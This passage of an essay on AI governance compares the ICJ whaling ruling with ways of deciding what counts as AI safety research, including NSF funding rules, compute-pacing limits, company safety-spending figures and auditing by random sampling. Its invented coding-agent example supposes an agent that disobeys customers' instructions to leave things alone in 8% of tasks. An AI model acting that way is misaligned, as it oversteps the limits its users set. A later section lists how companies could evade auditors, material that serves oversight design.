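The catch differed widely from the plan. Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season, but only about 450 a year on average, and 103 in 2012–13. It killed no humpbacks, at the request of the commission's chair. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and its main ship could not haul larger ones aboard. Japan blamed the low minke catch on a fire and on sabotage by protesters, but the catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the sabotage it described.

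A small catch does not prove that a programme is unscientific. Japan weakened its case by never revising its aims or targets, and by arguing that the smaller catch would still give useful results if the research took longer or was less precise. If that was true, Japan had not shown why it needed 850 whales a year.

After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's aims. The judges expected the main results to come later, but the first six-year phase had already ended.

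The judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. They did not need to decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling, because the bans covered all whaling except subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples and whaling under the research exemption. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". If the case had depended on motive, that statement might have been the main evidence. The judges used it only to reject Japan's claim that its choice of species showed a scientific purpose.

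### The dissenting judges

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* (2014) argued that nobody can decide what Japan's whaling was for without examining what Japan was trying to do. Abraham thought Australia was in effect accusing Japan of bad faith by claiming that it hid commercial interests behind the appearance of research. He thought such an accusation required solid evidence, but that the majority had relied on doubts and suppositions and made Japan prove its innocence.

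Abraham is right that an accusation of dishonesty needs stronger proof than a badly explained sample size. But a programme can be out of proportion to its aims without anyone lying. Scientists may ask for a large sample because the meat pays for their work, and sincerely believe they need it. The majority's test can catch such cases, which makes it useful for AI research, where outsiders rarely know what a team believes. Because sincere teams can fail the test, failing it does not show covert cooperation.

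An activity can be scientific research and yet not be for purposes of scientific research, a distinction that Yusuf (2014) found paradoxical in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*. The distinction makes sense when the amount of activity exceeds what the research needs. Suppose a clinic takes ten vials of blood for a test that needs one, and sells the other nine. The test is real, but it doesn't explain why the clinic took so much blood.

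Yusuf also objected that the treaty contains no standard of reasonableness, and that reviewing a research plan is the job of the commission's Scientific Committee. Scientists do disagree about such plans, and judges are poorly placed to settle those disagreements. In this case, though, the majority relied heavily on what Japan's expert conceded and on Japan's own calculations, which showed a shortfall (50 against 131) that a judge could recognize without training in biology.

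Owada (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, disagreed with the majority about the treaty's basic character and how to apply it. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Owada and the whale*, he rejected the argument that the treaty had evolved as the environment changed, and saw it as an attempt to "change the rules of the game" that its members had agreed in 1946. A laboratory could make a similar complaint if a reviewer judged an old project by a new standard, which is a good reason to publish the standard before the work starts.

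### What the National Science Foundation would not fund

The court judged a programme that had been running for years, but a funder has to judge a proposal before there are any results. In 2023 the National Science Foundation invited proposals for research on the safety of AI systems that learn from data. It excluded projects that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard performance measures unrelated to safety. Its example of such a measure was accuracy on standard tasks.

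Whether a project is in scope under this rule depends on how it makes a system safer. Suppose one team wants to train a larger image classifier for cars because it will misread fewer road signs. The gain in safety comes from ordinary accuracy, so the project is out of scope. Another team wants the classifier to hand control back to the driver when it is unsure. That project is in scope because it would make the car safer even if the classifier misread as many signs as before.

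One reader of the call objected that the exclusion is narrower than it seems, because it rules out only projects that make a system safer by making it less incompetent. A project that improves a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in) might still qualify. A tool for understanding models might also qualify, even if it turns out to help capability researchers more than safety researchers. In both cases the capability externality could be large, but the claimed safety benefit would not depend on standard performance.

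RLHF would probably have qualified as well, despite its commercial value, because it made InstructGPT safer even as scores on several standard tests fell.

The objection is correct, but a narrow exclusion has advantages for a funder. Reviewers can usually tell from a proposal how the work is supposed to improve safety, but they would have to predict who will use the results in order to estimate its capability externality. The rule removes an easy form of safetywashing without excluding most useful research. It is much too weak to slow AI development, but the foundation did not write it for that purpose.

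### Counting compute

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, do want to slow it. They would restrict the computing power, or compute, that AI companies use to make models more capable, either by law or through voluntary commitments. They want a definition of "capabilities activities" that meets three requirements:

- Substantially cutting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
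- This should remain true even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the limit.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

A definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a less sweeping one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and lets outsiders keep using the models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The safety exclusion would presumably cover a filter that blocks questions about nerve gas, but not a better general method of training models on human preferences. If the exclusions proved hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both and counting that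 work as capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield think the boundaries are too fuzzy to pin down, so they do not claim to measure whether a given activity will really improve capability. When in doubt, they would rather count too much as capabilities than too little. Suppose a company is allowed to spend 15% of its compute on capabilities activities. If it passes off another 5% as safety work, it really spends 20%, a third more than the limit. If auditors wrongly count a harmless safety project that uses 1% as capabilities, the company has 14% left for capability research, and progress is only a little slower than intended.

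Counting too much work as capability research can still hurt safety research. Once auditors count a safety project this way, it competes with capability research for the same 15%, and a company under commercial pressure may cut the safety project first. An exclusion for narrow safety work reduces this danger, but it does not help projects that improve both safety and capability.

The compute limit proposal also treats activities that use very little compute as negligible. This makes sense for enforcing a limit, since misclassifying a tiny project hardly changes total compute use. But a project's compute use is a poor guide to how much it matters. RLHF used very little compute compared with pretraining, yet it became part of ChatGPT.

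Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter definition that counts all compute with any positive effect on capability, even if the work also improves safety. Anthropic's 14-day rule instead depends on what a project aims at. Dean and Larsen admit many edge cases, but think the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot use the exempt compute for work with large capability externalities. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

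### What a company's safety share includes

Companies seldom define safety this carefully when they say how much they spend on it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years. That is a fixed amount of compute, though it is easy to misremember as a fixed share of OpenAI's total. Suppose a company has 100 units when it makes such a promise and doubles its compute every year. If the team gets 20 units a year, its share falls to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. If the 20 units are a total for all four years, the share is smaller still. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute.

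Even an accurate figure depends on what the company includes. Dean and Larsen give an example of how a company might divide its compute:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research and development with minimal effect on capability | 4% |
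| Idle | 7% |

The company could report four different shares for safety without changing the work its computers do. It could say that safety gets 4% of its compute, or 6% of its research compute. If it adds the misuse classifiers to both the safety work and the research total, safety's share is 11%. If it then reclassifies a tenth of its capability research as alignment, because that work trains models to follow instructions, the share reaches 20%.

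Staff figures have the same problem. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to work that included security and monitoring as well as alignment. A security engineer who prevents model theft does useful safety work but also protects the company's most valuable property. Staff numbers are also a poor guide to how much compute those employees can use.

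In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants independent auditors to check such figures. He points out that a company could mislead them about the compute they can see, or do forbidden work on compute they don't know about. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks that describes perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category. Auditors would pick the projects at random, with those that use more compute more likely to be chosen.

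If a disguised capability project used 10% of the compute in that category, it would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent draws:

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

A project that used 1% of the compute would have a 26% chance of appearing in any one report, but would almost certainly appear in at least one report over a year. Splitting it into smaller projects would not help the company hide it, because together they would use the same amount of compute. The auditors would still have to recognise what the project was.

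### One project under the three tests

Suppose an AI company sells a coding agent that writes and edits software on customers' computers. When a customer tells it to leave something alone, such as a database, it disobeys in 8% of tasks. The company trains two new versions and describes both as safety research meant to make the agent respect such restrictions. All the numbers are invented.

| | Practice tasks with restrictions | Ordinary programming tasks | Restrictions broken | Success at ordinary programming |
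|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | – | 8% | 60% |
| Small run | 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 60% |
| Large run | 5,000 | 35,000 | 2% | 66% |

The small run would probably pass the court's test, because every practice task relates to the stated aim. The team should also have considered a simpler safeguard, such as software permissions that prevent the agent from opening the database. Similarly, the judges expected evidence that Japan had considered studying whales without killing them, though they did not require it to use such methods wherever they existed.

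The large run would probably fail. It uses eight times as many tasks to reduce violations by one more percentage point, and most of those tasks have nothing to do with restrictions. The small run did not make the agent any worse at programming, so the team could not explain the other 35,000 tasks as a safeguard against the agent forgetting how to program, like the pretraining data that OpenAI mixed into InstructGPT's training.

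Both runs would probably qualify under the National Science Foundation's rule. Five of the six points of improvement came without any change in ordinary programming, so better programming is not the main reason the agent became safer. But a reviewer who saw only the large run's results could not know this.

Dean and Larsen would count the large run as capability research. They might also count the small run, even though its programming score did not change, because engineers who can trust the agent to respect restrictions can leave it to work alone on the company's next model. On Westover and Sheffield's approach, there is a fair case for calling the small run a narrow safety activity, but little case for calling the large run one.

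A funder could reasonably support the large run while an auditor counted it against a compute limit, because the funder asks whether the project makes the agent safer by some route other than general performance, and the auditor asks whether it speeds up AI. The court's test is the most useful for judging the company's description. Under that test, the company can fairly call the small run safety research, but it should not describe the large one that way without mentioning the improvement in programming.

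None of this shows whether the large run does more good than harm. If a better programming agent helps the company build a dangerous model sooner, the extra percentage point may not be worth it, but judging that requires an estimate of the harm.

### How a company could game each test

The company could make the large run look reasonable by giving it a broader aim, such as "dependable software agents". Ordinary programming tasks would then seem relevant, and someone applying the court's test would not question the aim. The company could also demand more precision than it needs, so that only a very large run would do, which is close to what Australia accused Japan of doing. After losing the case, Japan designed a new Antarctic programme with an annual target of 333 minke whales. So a government or company can respond to the test by writing a better plan, though Japan's new target was also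 less than half the old one.

The company could satisfy the National Science Foundation by applying for a grant for the 5,000 restricted tasks and paying for the rest itself. It could also choose a standard test on which the agent does not improve and leave out one on which it does.

Under a compute limit, the company could call the ordinary programming tasks narrow product development, since customers want an agent that programs well. It could also rent outside compute and not report it. Dean and Larsen warn that misclassification and the use of outside compute can both happen without deliberate deception. An engineer whose project would otherwise have to wait may sincerely come to see it as safety work.

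A description that helps a project pass one test can make another harder to pass. Describing the large run as work on "dependable software agents" might satisfy a court, but it would make the run harder to pass off as a narrow safety activity. An assessor should therefore compare what the company tells its funder, its auditor and its customers about the same project.

### What an outside assessor would need

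For the coding agent, an assessor would need:

- The aim and a numerical target, both written before training began.
- The smaller runs and simpler safeguards that the team tried or rejected, with its reasons.
- The contents of the training data, and the name of the person who decided how much to use.
- Results for every version on both restrictions and ordinary programming.
- The compute used, including any from outside the company.
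- A list of later models that used the data, the code or the agent itself.
- The names of whoever paid for the work, and what they received in return.

She should also ask for a comparison run on only the 35,000 ordinary tasks. If that run reduced violations from 8% to 3%, the agent would be safer mainly because it had become a better programmer, and the project would look much more like the kind the National Science Foundation excluded. If violations stayed at 8%, the team could no longer defend the extra tasks by saying they make the agent more obedient.

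Dean and Larsen would have companies log much of this information, including who owns each research job, which code and data it uses, and which other jobs it starts. Such a log would show how large a run was, but the assessor would need to question the people who designed it to learn why they wanted it that large. The International Court of Justice never heard directly from the scientists who designed JARPA II, so it had to infer their reasons from documents and from what others said. An assessor at an AI company should interview team members separately, because managers may have given them different accounts of the project's purpose, as Biopreparat's managers did.
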